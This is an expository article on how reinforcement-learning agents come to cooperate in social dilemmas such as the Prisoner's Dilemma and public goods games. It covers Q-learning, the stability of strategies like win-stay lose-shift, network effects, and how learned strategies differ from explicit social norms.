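# How learning agents come to cooperate in social dilemmas, and why what they learn differs from an explicit social norm

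## What are social dilemmas, learned strategies and explicit norms?

In a social dilemma, each participant gains by acting selfishly, but all would be better off if everyone cooperated. Fishers who share a stock of fish face one, as do neighbours who share a river that somebody has to keep clean. Social scientists and biologists have studied social dilemmas for decades, mostly through small games whose payoffs fit in a table. Computer scientists encounter them when they put several learning programs in the same environment and reward each for its own results.

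Such a program, or agent, usually learns by reinforcement learning: it tries actions, receives a number as a reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Agents that learn this way sometimes come to cooperate in social dilemmas without being told to. People can also cooperate by following norms, which are rules such as "whoever is on duty cleans the river". They can put these rules into words, compare them with what somebody did, and enforce them with punishment or praise. The two kinds of cooperation can look exactly alike to an observer, so explaining how they differ requires precise definitions of the dilemma, of what an agent learns in it, and of a norm.

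### The dilemma

In the smallest version two players choose at the same time between cooperating (C) and defecting (D). Four letters stand for the possible payoffs. R is the reward that each player gets when both cooperate, and P is the punishment that each gets when both defect. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count a game as a social dilemma when these payoffs meet four conditions:

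1. R > P: mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection.
2. R > S: cooperating with a cooperator pays more than cooperating with a defector.
3. 2R > T + S: steady cooperation pays more than taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both.

The fourth condition gives the reasons to defect. If T > R, a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, a motive Leibo and colleagues call greed. If P > S, a player who expects the other to defect does better by defecting too, a motive they call fear. Their three standard examples differ in which of these motives are present.

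| Game | T | R | P | S | Motive to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | greed |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | fear |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | greed and fear |

In Chicken and the Stag Hunt, cooperating is sometimes a player's best choice. In the Stag Hunt, a player who is sure the partner will cooperate has no reason to defect, since cooperating gets 4 and defecting gets 3. In Chicken, a player who expects the other to defect does best to cooperate, since that gets 1 and defecting gets 0. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a social dilemma in the strict sense, because each player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, yet two defectors get 1 each where two cooperators would get 3 each.

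The donation game is a simple Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who cooperates loses c, the cost, and gives the other player a larger benefit, b. A player who defects loses nothing and gives nothing. Hence R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, use b = 5 and c = 1 in several of their simulations, which makes R = 4, S = −1, T = 5 and P = 0. Defecting avoids the cost, so a player gets 1 more by defecting whether the partner cooperates (5 instead of 4) or defects (0 instead of −1). Geng and colleagues show that if the two players meet only once, mutual defection is the only outcome in which each player's choice is the best reply to the other's. Both players then get 0, although each would get 4 if both cooperated.

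The public goods game carries the same conflict into a group. Each player holds some money and may put it into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the contents of the pot and shares the result equally among all players, whoever contributed. Take four players with one unit each and a multiplier of 1.6. A unit in the pot becomes 1.6 units, and each of the four receives a quarter of that, 0.4. The giver has paid 1 and got 0.4 back, a loss of 0.6. The other three have gained 0.4 each, or 1.2 together, so the gift is worth more to them than it costs the giver. A player's payoff depends on how many of the others contribute:

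| Others who contribute | Payoff for keeping | Payoff for contributing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

In every row, a player earns 0.6 more by keeping the unit than by contributing it. But all four players earn more if everyone contributes (1.6 each, bottom right) than if everyone keeps their unit (1.0 each, top left). This conflict exists only when the multiplier is between 1 and the number of players. Below 1, the pot returns less in total than the players put in, so nobody should contribute. Above the number of players, each player gets back more than they contribute, so contributing is in their own interest.

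People have played games with exactly these proportions in experiments. In the first experiment of *Discriminatory punishment undermines the enforcement of group cooperation*, 144 participants in groups of four each had 20 monetary units to keep or contribute. Contributing the 20 units produced 32 for the group, or 8 for each member. In *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, 182 male volunteers could contribute any part of their 20 units. If all four members of a group contributed everything, each earned 32. If one contributed nothing and the other three contributed everything, the free-rider earned 44 and the others earned 24 each. These payoffs are 20 times the 1.6, 2.2 and 1.2 in the table.

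### What a learner learns

A reinforcement learner starts without any of these tables. It learns by repeating a loop, which Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) describe in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (MARL stands for multi-agent reinforcement learning). The agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, which the agent uses to change its policy, the mapping from its observations to the probabilities of its actions. When the joint actions of several agents change a shared state and give each agent its own reward, the loop becomes a Markov game.

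The agent tries to maximise the discounted return, which is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by the discount factor γ once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later, and a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 10. With γ = 0.999, the value Geng and colleagues used in their simulations, the same stream adds up to 1,000. An agent with a discount factor of 0 considers only the next reward, so it plays every round of a dilemma as if it were the only one.

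Q-learning is a simple method for finding a good policy. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The estimate stands for the return that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and from then on always picks the action it rates best. After each step the agent corrects the estimate it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the state that followed, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate among the actions available in s′. The term in brackets is the error, the difference between what the step now appears to be worth and what the agent expected. The learning rate α determines how much of the error the agent corrects in one update.

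For example, two agents repeatedly play the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. Each agent's state is the pair of moves from the previous round, with its own move first. Both have just cooperated, so one agent is in state CC, where its estimate for defecting is 18. It defects while its partner cooperates, so it receives a reward of 5 and moves to state DC. Suppose its estimates in DC are 10 for cooperating and 12 for defecting, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The step's estimated value is then 5 + 0.9 × 12 = 15.8, which gives an error of 15.8 − 18 = −2.2. The agent adds a tenth of this error, −0.22, to its old estimate for defecting in CC, which falls to 17.78. The estimate falls even though the agent received the highest payoff in the game, because of the state that the defection led to. A Q-learner can learn from its partner's reactions only through the term for the next state's value, γ max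 Q(s′, a′).

The agent tried defecting because it did not always choose the action it rated highest. If it had, it might never have discovered that another action was better. A common method is to choose the highest-rated action with probability 1 − ε and a random action with probability ε. Leibo and colleagues started ε at 1, so that every action was random, and lowered it to 0.1 during training.

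A table of estimates is enough for the four states of this example, but it is impractical for agents that observe a coloured picture of a grid world. For those agents, researchers use a neural network to compute the estimates from the picture. Other methods adjust the policy's probabilities directly, and actor-critic methods combine the two approaches, with one part choosing actions and another estimating their value. All these methods produce numbers, in a table or in a network. An agent's learned strategy is how it behaves when it acts on those numbers, including how it responds to other agents.

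### Independent learners and their moving target

The update rule contains no term for the other player, so an agent that uses it in a game is an independent learner. It learns from its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, introduced the term to distinguish these agents from joint action learners, which also observe the other agents' actions and learn a value for each combination of actions. With two players and two actions each, an independent learner keeps two values and a joint action learner keeps four.

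That difference grows quickly. Ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), while an independent learner still has only five actions to rate in any state. The extra information may also help very little. Claus and Boutilier let pairs of agents play a game in which both received 10 if their choices matched and nothing otherwise. After the same number of rounds, joint action learners coordinated only slightly more reliably than independent learners. This was a game of common interest, so the result shows only that independent learners can coordinate when neither can gain from the other's loss.

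Independent learning is weak because it assumes a stationary environment, in which the same action in the same state always has the same prospects. Q-learning reliably finds the true values in such an environment, but Claus and Boutilier point out that this guarantee no longer holds when the partner is also learning, because the environment is then non-stationary. In the Stag Hunt, if the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 4p on average and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. If the partner cooperates 30 per cent of the time, defecting is better, by 1.6 to 1.2. If the partner moves to 70 per cent, cooperating is better, by 2.8 to 2.4. An agent that had learned to defect would now be making the wrong choice, even though the game's payoffs have not changed. Maisonhaute and colleagues use the usual name for this, the moving target problem.

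In the worked step above, 12 is the number most likely to be out of date. It summarizes what has tended to follow when the agent defected against this partner. If the partner has since become more forgiving, 12 is too low, and the agent will be warier of defection than it has reason to be. If the partner has become harsher, 12 is too high. The agent has to defect again to find out whether 12 is still accurate.

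Leibo and colleagues accept the agents' independence and treat it as a form of bounded rationality, in which no agent reasons about how the other is learning. They study the social effects that follow when each agent uses such a rule. This is reasonable for describing a population of simple learners, but an engineer who needs the agents to cooperate has more cause to worry, because nothing in the method directs them towards the outcome that is best for both.

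What an agent learns also depends on its training partners. In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. Maisonhaute and colleagues note that the term is also used more loosely for agents that share a learning algorithm but have separate policies. In both cases, an agent may learn to do well with partners of its own kind without ever encountering any other kind.

### Four strategies for repeated play

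An agent that remembers only the last round of a repeated game can be in one of four states, CC, CD, DC or DD, with its own move listed first. If it always makes the same move in a given state, it has sixteen possible policies, because each state allows two moves. Four of these policies, all of which begin by cooperating, come up often in research on cooperation.

| Strategy | after CC | after CD | after DC | after DD |
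|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | D | D | C |

The always-cooperate strategy ignores what the partner does. Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until somebody defects and then defects in every later round. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned one of the two higher payoffs (5 or 4 in the donation game above) and switches if it earned one of the two lower ones (0 or −1). It therefore cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects if they made different moves.

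The strategies respond differently to mistakes. Suppose two players using the same strategy are cooperating, and one defects once by accident. Two players who always cooperate return to mutual cooperation in the next round. Two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting forever, each punishing the other's last defection, and their average payoff drops from 4 to 2. Two grim trigger players defect forever after and get 0. Two win-stay lose-shift players both defect for one round, treat the result as a loss, and then return to cooperation.

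The order changes against a partner who always defects. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger lose 1 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Always cooperate loses 1 in every round. Win-stay lose-shift loses 1 in every second round, because it tries cooperation again after each mutual defection. Trying again helps when a partner defected by mistake, but leads to further losses when the partner defects deliberately.

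### The norm as a yes-or-no function

None of these strategies is yet a rule like "whoever is on duty cleans the river." *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) defines such a rule, or norm, as a function. The function takes an agent's history, which is the states the agent has been in and the actions it took in them, and returns 0 if the history complies with the norm and 1 if it violates it.

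Oldenburg and Tan's examples come from a simulated world where agents gain reward by eating apples and take a small penalty for any other action. The apples regrow more slowly as a nearby river becomes polluted, so all the agents depend on someone cleaning it. Each agent has a marked territory, and some are identifiable as cleaners by their appearance. Oldenburg and Tan write norms for this world in two forms.

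A prohibition consists of a kind of action and a forbidden effect. For example, a property rule forbids an agent from moving onto a cell that has apples and lies in foreign territory. The function returns 1 as soon as an agent makes such a move.

An obligation consists of a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, if the river is more than 30 per cent polluted and the agent is a cleaner, it must clean the river within the next 20 steps. If pollution passes the threshold at step 100, a cleaner that eats apples until step 115 and cleans at step 118 has complied. A cleaner that has not cleaned by step 120 is in violation, whether it was eating apples or got stuck on the way to the river. An agent that does not look like a cleaner cannot violate this norm. Oldenburg and Tan remark that obligations and prohibitions are interchangeable in principle, because one can rewrite a ban on some effect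 as a duty to avoid it. They keep both because some norms are more natural in one form than the other.

A norm specifies much less than a policy, which fixes the probability of every action in every situation. The river norm only classifies past conduct as a breach or not, and it leaves open which route the cleaner takes, how many apples it eats on the way and what it does for the rest of the day. A vast number of policies comply with it. A policy, however, doesn't classify actions as breaches. In the donation game, the figure of 17.78 ranks defection against cooperation for one agent with one partner, but it doesn't show whether defecting in that situation would breach any norm.

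An explicit norm is a rule in words or symbols that sorts conduct into compliant and violating, so that agents can state, check and enforce it. To state the river norm, agents need a threshold, a deadline and shared terms for the river, pollution, cleaners and cleaning. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* (Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues, 2014) lists the formats that researchers have used to represent norms in software agents, some more explicit than others. A formula in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, specifies what an agent has to do. In another format, a norm is one digit in a string of ones and zeros, which shows whether the norm is present but not what it requires.

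Checking whether an agent has followed a norm requires a record of the past. A snapshot of a dirty river and a cleaner eating apples does not show whether the cleaner broke the norm, because that depends on when the pollution passed 30 per cent. Checking also requires a view of the relevant events. Oldenburg and Tan's agents see the whole world and everything the other agents do. Leibo and colleagues' agents see only 15 squares ahead and 10 to the side, so they could not tell whether somebody behind them had cleaned a river.

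A verdict of "violation" changes nothing unless somebody attaches a sanction to it: a reward or punishment that one agent gives another in response to its conduct. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish conventions, such as driving on one side of the road, from essential norms, such as carrying one's litter home. Conventions hardly need sanctions, because everyone wants to keep them as long as the others do. An essential norm asks people to act against their own interest for the benefit of the group, so somebody always has a reason to break it. The norms that address social dilemmas are essential norms. Many designers of software systems leave sanctions to a special enforcement agent with the authority to impose them. Oldenburg and Tan instead have each agent deduct a penalty from its own reward when it violates a norm it believes to be in force. In the human experiments above, punishment was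 left to the players. The 144 participants played two blocks of 20 rounds, and in one block they could punish one another at the end of each round. The 182 volunteers could punish once they knew what the others had contributed, and they paid for it with their own money. The punisher bears that cost alone while the whole group benefits if the punishment works, so enforcing the rule of a public goods game can itself become a public goods game.

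One norm for the repeated donation game is never to defect against a partner who cooperated in the previous round. An observer can check compliance by searching the history for a D by the agent directly after a C by the partner. Two agents that have cooperated since the first round comply whichever of the four strategies each follows, because all four produce the same unbroken run of C. The strategies differ only in off-path situations, which rarely or never arise while the agents play as they have learned to.

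The four strategies behave differently when such a situation is forced. After accidentally defecting, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift players defect again even though the partner had cooperated, so they break the norm a second time. Tit-for-tat and always-cooperate players go back to cooperating. Tit-for-tat even resembles a person who follows the norm and punishes breaches of it, since it answers every defection with a defection. But the same unbroken run of C fits a stricter norm equally well, which is never to defect at all, and only the always-cooperate strategy follows that norm in every situation.

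A tit-for-tat player may be just a table with four entries. It has no representation of the rule that an observer infers from its moves, and it cannot judge what one stranger does to another. Whether agents that cooperate without these abilities have a norm depends on what having a norm means. *Mathematical frameworks for the analysis of norms* (Sontuoso, 2024) reports a common account in which people follow a social norm because of what they believe others will do and what they believe others think ought to be done.

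## When do agents that learn independently come to cooperate?

Independent learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma usually end up defecting. Suppose two Q-learners without memory play the donation game, in which a cooperator gives up c = 1 so that the other player receives b = 3. Cooperating earns 1 less than defecting in any single round, and future rewards cannot make up the difference, because an agent without memory is in the same state after either move. Geng and colleagues show that the disadvantage of cooperating is exactly c at every rate of exploration, so an agent that learns to defect here has learned the payoffs correctly.

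Memory changes the problem because a partner that remembers earlier moves can respond to them. Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, applied Q-learning to the repeated game when most research on reinforcement learning dealt with single agents or with agents whose interests coincided. Later experiments with Q-learners produced cooperation in some cases and not in others, partly because defection remains stable even between agents with memory. If the partner always defects, the agent's moves don't affect the partner's next move, so defecting is again better by c in every state. Cooperating can be the better choice only if it affects something that matters later, such as the partner's next move, and the agent gives later rewards enough weight.

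### A test for stability

Geng and colleagues give a test for whether a joint strategy is stable under learning. A joint strategy prescribes one action to each agent for each thing it may observe. For every agent and every observation, the test compares what each action would earn in the long run if the agent took it now and everyone followed the joint strategy afterwards. If the prescribed action always earns strictly the most, the joint strategy is stable. Agents whose estimates are close to the correct values then move closer still, and small disturbances die out.

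The proof avoids the moving target problem by covering only the neighbourhood of such a solution. If the best action is worth at least 0.8 more than the next best everywhere, no agent changes which action it rates highest as long as every estimate is within 0.4 of its correct value. The agents' policies then stay constant while their estimates change, so each agent faces a stationary environment, where Q-learning works as intended. Geng and colleagues prove that the same test applies to actor-critic learners when exploration is rare. The agents in this account don't consider how their moves affect what their partners learn, as they would in opponent shaping.

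The result is local and describes the average course of learning at a small learning rate. It identifies the points where learners can settle, but not which one they will reach.

### Which strategies pass

Win-stay lose-shift can sustain cooperation if the agents are patient enough. With b = 3 and c = 1, mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection pays 0. If two win-stay lose-shift players have been cooperating and one defects once, the defector gets 3 in that round.

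| Round | Keep cooperating | Defect once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 and later | 2 | 2 |

Both players defect for one round and then return to cooperation, as they do after an accidental defection. The defector gains 1 immediately and loses 2 a round later, which is worth 2γ today, where γ is the discount factor. Cooperating is therefore better if 2γ > 1, or γ > 1/2. In general, the defector gains c and loses b − c one round later, so cooperating is better if γ > c/(b − c).

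The strategy also has to be the best reply in the other three states. After mutual defection the comparison is the same, because the partner is about to cooperate. After mismatched moves the partner is about to defect, so cooperating would cost 1 and delay the return to mutual cooperation by a round. Defecting, as the strategy prescribes, is therefore better at any discount factor. Since γ is always below 1, the strategy can be the best reply in all four states only if the benefit is more than twice the cost.

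Grim trigger requires less patience than win-stay lose-shift. A defector gains 1 and then loses 2 in every later round, and those losses are worth 2γ/(1 − γ) today. They exceed the gain when γ is above 1/3, or c/b in general. An agent with a discount factor of 0.4 would therefore keep cooperating against grim trigger but not against win-stay lose-shift.

These figures assume that exploration is negligible, and grim trigger works poorly when it is not. An agent with exploration rate ε makes the unintended move with probability ε/2. At ε = 0.1, a grim trigger player in the punishment phase cooperates by accident in 5 per cent of rounds. If its partner happens to cooperate in the same round, both return to mutual cooperation. For a very patient agent, the chance of restoring cooperation this way outweighs the payoff it gives up by cooperating, so defecting for ever is no longer its best reply.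 By Geng and colleagues' formula, this happens in this game when the discount factor is above about 0.97.

Even where grim trigger is stable, it may produce very little cooperation. With an error rate of ε = 0.01, two grim trigger players who are cooperating stop in about one round in 100. They start again only when both cooperate by mistake in the same round, which happens about once in 40,000 rounds. In the long run they cooperate with each other in one round in 400, while two win-stay lose-shift players with the same error rate do so in about 98 per cent of rounds.

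Tit-for-tat fails the test at almost any discount factor and any level of exploration. Against a tit-for-tat partner, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by c now and raises it by b one round later, whatever happened before. If γb is greater than c, the agent should cooperate in every state, including those where tit-for-tat would retaliate. If γb is smaller, it should defect in every state. Two tit-for-tat players who never make a mistake never have to retaliate, but exploration leads them into situations where they would, and there a patient agent learns that cooperating earns more than retaliating. It therefore drifts towards always cooperating, which is also unstable because an agent gains c by defecting against a partner who always cooperates.

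| Strategy | Condition, exploration negligible | With b = 3, c = 1 | With b = 3, c = 1, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | always stable | always stable | always stable |
| Grim trigger | γ > c/b | γ above 0.33 | γ between 0.39 and 0.97 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | γ > c/(b − c) | γ above 0.50 | γ above 0.65 |
| Tit-for-tat | never stable | never stable | never stable |
| Always cooperate | never stable | never stable | never stable |

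Exploration raises the bar for win-stay lose-shift as well. In this game no discount factor is high enough once ε exceeds about 0.23.

Tit-for-tat appears as a passing stage when agents choose between whole strategies instead of single moves. Geng and colleagues gave a population of actor-critic learners a hundred strategies, each defined by its probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated and its probability of cooperating after the partner defected. The benefit of cooperation was 5 and the cost 1. From a random start, the population moved first to defection, then through tit-for-tat to a generous version that still cooperates after about a quarter of defections. It then kept cycling between generous tit-for-tat, always cooperating and a strategy that does the opposite of tit-for-tat, while cooperation stayed close to 100 per cent.

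### Getting out of defection

Always defecting passes the test too, so learners that begin there need something to push them out. One such push comes from starting estimates that are too high. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace the path exactly for two players that share one table of estimates. ("Collude" is the economists' word: when the players are competing sellers, cooperation means keeping prices high.)

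The players start by defecting in every state. Mutual defection gives a low reward, so their estimate of the value of defecting after mutual defection falls below their estimate for cooperating, which is optimistic and still untested. They then cooperate once, but defect again in the next round because they still rate defection higher after mutual cooperation. This alternation lowers their estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation. When that estimate drops below the one for cooperating, the players have learned win-stay lose-shift, and they keep playing it.

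The starting values must lie within certain limits. In the game with b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, alternating in this way is worth about 9.5 to a player about to defect, and permanent cooperation is worth 20. The estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation must start between these two values, and the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection must start between 0, the value of permanent defection, and 9.5. Bertrand and colleagues prove that the players then reach win-stay lose-shift when they don't explore, and extend the proof to small rates of exploration. The discount factor must again exceed c/(b − c). However, sharing a table makes cooperation easier to learn, because the players always change strategy at the same time.

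Chance in the agents' experience can have a similar effect. Geng and colleagues' agents average over a batch of experiences before each update. This average fluctuates more in smaller batches, in proportion to one over the square root of the batch size. They tested the effect in a one-shot Stag Hunt with R = 4, S = 0, T = 2 and P = 1, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. An agent among defectors usually gets 0 when it tries cooperating, but it gets 4 if its partner happens to be exploring too. These lucky encounters have little effect on the average of a large batch, but in a small batch a single 4 can raise the estimate for cooperating above the estimate for defecting.

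In this game, luck is much less likely to destroy cooperation than to start it. In Geng and colleagues' approximation for rare exploration, the rate of leaving either outcome falls exponentially with the batch size, and the exponent is 64 times as large for leaving cooperation as for leaving defection. They also ran 100 simulations for each batch size, starting from defection with exploration fixed at 10 per cent. Agents with smaller batches switched to cooperation sooner.

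The same paper reports that agents in the repeated donation game, with b = 5, c = 1 and batches of 64, moved from always defecting to win-stay lose-shift. Geng and colleagues credit sampling noise for this change too. The evidence is weaker than in the Stag Hunt, where only the batch size varied. In the donation game runs, exploration began at 100 per cent and declined to 1 per cent, so the agents had a long period of largely random play in which to discover cooperation. Noise can only move agents to a cooperative outcome that is already stable, and a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has no such outcome.

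### Cooperation from too little exploration

Q-learners sometimes cooperate even in the one-shot donation game, where cooperating is never a best reply. Suppose two identical learners both rate cooperating slightly higher than defecting. They mostly cooperate, do well, and rarely update their estimate for defecting. If that estimate becomes the higher one, both switch to defecting at the same time, and the estimate quickly falls because each now meets a defector. Their estimate for cooperating hardly changes while they are defecting, because they rarely cooperate. It is soon higher again, and they go back to cooperating.

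Geng and colleagues calculate that this see-saw can persist when ε is below 1 − √(c/b), which is about 0.29 for b = 2 and c = 1. At ε = 0.01 the agents rate cooperating above defecting about 99.5 per cent of the time, provided their starting estimates were optimistic enough. At ε = 0.5 only mutual defection remains. The agents' moves at ε = 0.01 would look like reliable cooperation, even though either agent could earn more by defecting. They don't learn this because they try defection too rarely, and mostly when the other is defecting too.

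Economists who study pricing algorithms have raised a related objection to the many simulations in their field that let exploration die out over time. They argue that this schedule produces the cooperation, and that what looks like punishment of a price-cutter may be a by-product of the learning process. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) respond by keeping the exploration and learning rates constant. Their two agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and remember one round. Each can follow any of the 16 memory-one strategies, giving 256 combinations. Because the agents never stop exploring, they never settle on one combination, so Meylahn and Schäfer ask what share of the time the agents spend in cooperative ones.

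Meylahn and Schäfer find that agents can spend most of their time playing cooperative strategies. To predict when, they compare the gap between the estimates for the two actions under win-stay lose-shift with the gap under always defecting, since chance can reverse a narrow gap more easily. For example, with negligible exploration, Geng and colleagues' formulas give a gap of c for always defecting and γ(b − c) − c for win-stay lose-shift after matching moves. If b = 3 and c = 1, the second gap stays below 1 however patient the agents are, so defection is sturdier, although both strategies are stable. If b = 5 and c is still 1, the second gap approaches 3 as the agents become more patient, and cooperation is sturdier. Meylahn and Schäfer's boundary sorted their simulations into cooperative and uncooperative cases with macro F1 scores between 0.85 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect and both classes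 have equal weight. This answers the critics on one point, since Q-learners can cooperate without exploration vanishing, though it still has to be modest.

Stale estimates may also explain a result from a larger group. *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas* (Mintz and Fu, 2024) simulated public goods games among five Q-learners without memory. Each contribution took 1 from the contributor and gave 0.9 to every member, so the contributor lost 0.1 overall and the other four gained 0.9 each. Over 100 runs of 500 rounds, agents with a high learning rate and a low discount factor reached a contribution rate of 85 per cent.

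Mintz and Fu's agents chose an action more often the higher they valued it, rather than following an ε-greedy rule. A setting called temperature controlled how strongly these values affected their choices. At the temperature in these runs, an agent that had correctly learned the difference of 0.1 would contribute about 45 per cent of the time. The other 40 percentage points of the contribution rate must therefore come from wrong estimates. Mintz and Fu point out that an agent's payoff depends mostly on the other members' actions, which makes a difference of 0.1 hard to detect. The runs were also short, so the contributions might not have lasted.

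### Groups that can damage their surroundings

A group of learners faces a harder problem than a pair, because no member can aim its response at the one who defected. Cooperation can still be stable if defection damages something that everyone uses. Geng and colleagues begin with a pair playing a donation game with two states. A gift is worth b_A = 5 in the productive state A and b_B = 2 in the degraded state B, and the donor loses c = 1 in either state. Any defection leads to B in the next round, and mutual cooperation leads back to A. Unconditional cooperation, which always fails in the ordinary repeated game, is stable here if the discount factor γ exceeds c/(b_A − b_B), which is 1/3. The agents do not need to remember what their partner did, because their moves determine the next state of the environment, and that state determines how much gifts are worth.

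The group version is a public goods game with k players and two multipliers, r_A in the prosperous state and a lower r_B in the degraded one. The prosperous state breaks down with a probability equal to the share of players who defect, so one defector in a group of four causes a risk of one in four. Recovery requires everyone to contribute. Geng and colleagues show that contributing in both states is stable when

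k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B), provided that γ(r_A − r_B) ≥ 1.

The simulations used r_A = 2.8, r_B = 1.2 and γ = 0.999. The proviso holds, since 0.999 × 1.6 is about 1.6. The limit on group size is about 4.4, so groups of three and four can sustain cooperation but groups of five cannot.

The limit comes from weighing the immediate loss from contributing against the expected damage from withholding. In a group of four, a contributed unit returns 2.8/4 = 0.7 to the contributor, an immediate loss of 0.3. Withholding it creates a one-in-four risk of a round in the degraded state, which would reduce each member's payoff by 1.6, or 0.4 on average. The expected damage exceeds the immediate loss, so contributing is better. In a group of five, the immediate loss is 0.44 and the expected damage is only 0.32, so withholding is better. A larger group reduces both the contributor's share of the return and the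 expected damage from one defection.

The proviso concerns the degraded state, where members must be willing to contribute to recovery. Take a group of three with the same multipliers but a discount factor of only 0.3. The size limit is then 3.28, so the group is small enough that its members would contribute to preserve the prosperous state. In the degraded state, however, a contributor immediately loses 0.6, and recovery is worth only 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.48. Nobody contributes, so full cooperation is not stable. When the proviso fails, stable full cooperation also requires a group size below r_B/(1 − γ(r_A − r_B)), which is about 2.3 here.

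A second cooperative strategy is to contribute only while the state is prosperous. If nobody explores, it is stable at γ = 0.999 in groups of up to about 1,800. As with grim trigger, this is because everyone stops contributing after one breakdown and the state never recovers. With exploration, such a breakdown eventually happens, so the high limit on group size has little practical value.

### Networks

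Geng and colleagues also placed 105 Q-learners in a network of overlapping groups and had each group play the two-state public goods game, with 100 runs per setting. Cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common as groups grew. The researchers then kept the group size at three and had each agent belong to two, four or eight groups. Agents that belonged to fewer groups cooperated sooner. Geng and colleagues attribute this to greater sampling noise, because an agent in fewer groups gathers fewer experiences between updates.

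Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, found an advantage for sparse networks in a different game. Each of their 32 agents learned a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with its own neural network. In every round an agent played a randomly drawn neighbour and could see that neighbour's previous move. The benefit was five times the cost, the discount factor 0.99 and the exploration rate 5 per cent. Son and colleagues generated 100 networks of each of three kinds and ran each for 100,000 rounds:

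- **Random networks**, in which every possible link exists with the same probability. Most runs ended in complete mutual defection once that probability exceeded 0.2, or about six neighbours per agent.
- **Networks with hubs**, in which new members prefer to attach to well-connected ones. Mutual defection stayed below 60 per cent when the average path between two agents was longer than three links, and in many networks with paths below 2.5 it rose above 80 per cent.
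- **Rewired regular networks**, which all have the same number of links. Mutual defection stayed below 60 per cent when the average path was longer than 3.5 links, and exceeded 90 per cent in some networks with paths shorter than three.

Son and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that an agent with many neighbours rarely faces the same strategy for several rounds in a row, which they compare to having a lower discount factor. With their payoffs, cooperating and defecting against tit-for-tat are equally good at a discount factor of γ = 0.2, which equals c/b in Geng and colleagues' formulas. This first explanation cannot account for the results on rewired networks, where the average number of neighbours stays the same. For these networks, they suggest that short paths let defection spread through the population faster.

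Sampling noise probably did not cause these results, because a denser network does not give the average agent more experience. Each agent starts one game per round and joins, on average, one that a neighbour starts. Sparse networks seem to favour cooperation for more than one reason, and neither paper has an experiment that separates them.

Letting agents choose their partners helped them learn to cooperate, except when they could recognize individuals but saw only one past move. In a second experiment by Son and colleagues, any agent could select any other, and each setting had 20 runs of 200,000 rounds. When agents saw only a candidate's past moves, mutual cooperation became common whether they saw one, five or ten of them. When they saw one past move and a number identifying the candidate, mutual cooperation fell below 30 per cent of interactions. Son and colleagues explain that recognizing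 individuals leaves cooperators with more to learn than defectors. A defector only has to learn to exploit the partner it picks, while a cooperator attracts many partners and has to learn separately to retaliate against each one that exploits it. When agents saw five or ten past moves along with the number, they relied less on identity and mutual cooperation rose above 50 per cent.

### Where the theory stops

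The stability test applies to agents that keep a separate estimate for each action in each of a finite number of observations. A neural network computes all its estimates from the same weights, so an update after one observation can change the preferred action in others. The proof assumes this doesn't happen near a solution. Bertrand and colleagues report that deep Q-learners, which use neural networks, show the same collusive behaviour in experiments, and Son and colleagues' agents cooperate under some conditions. These results are encouraging, but the games are still tiny.

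The theory also assumes a fixed game, and agents may not know which game they are in. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, trained deep Q-learners on two-player public goods games whose multiplier varied. The game is a social dilemma at a multiplier of 1.5 but not at 3.5, which exceeds the number of players. When the agents saw only a noisy version of the multiplier, they cooperated less, both in the dilemmas and in the games where contributing was in their own interest. Reputation and an added internal reward restored much of the cooperation.

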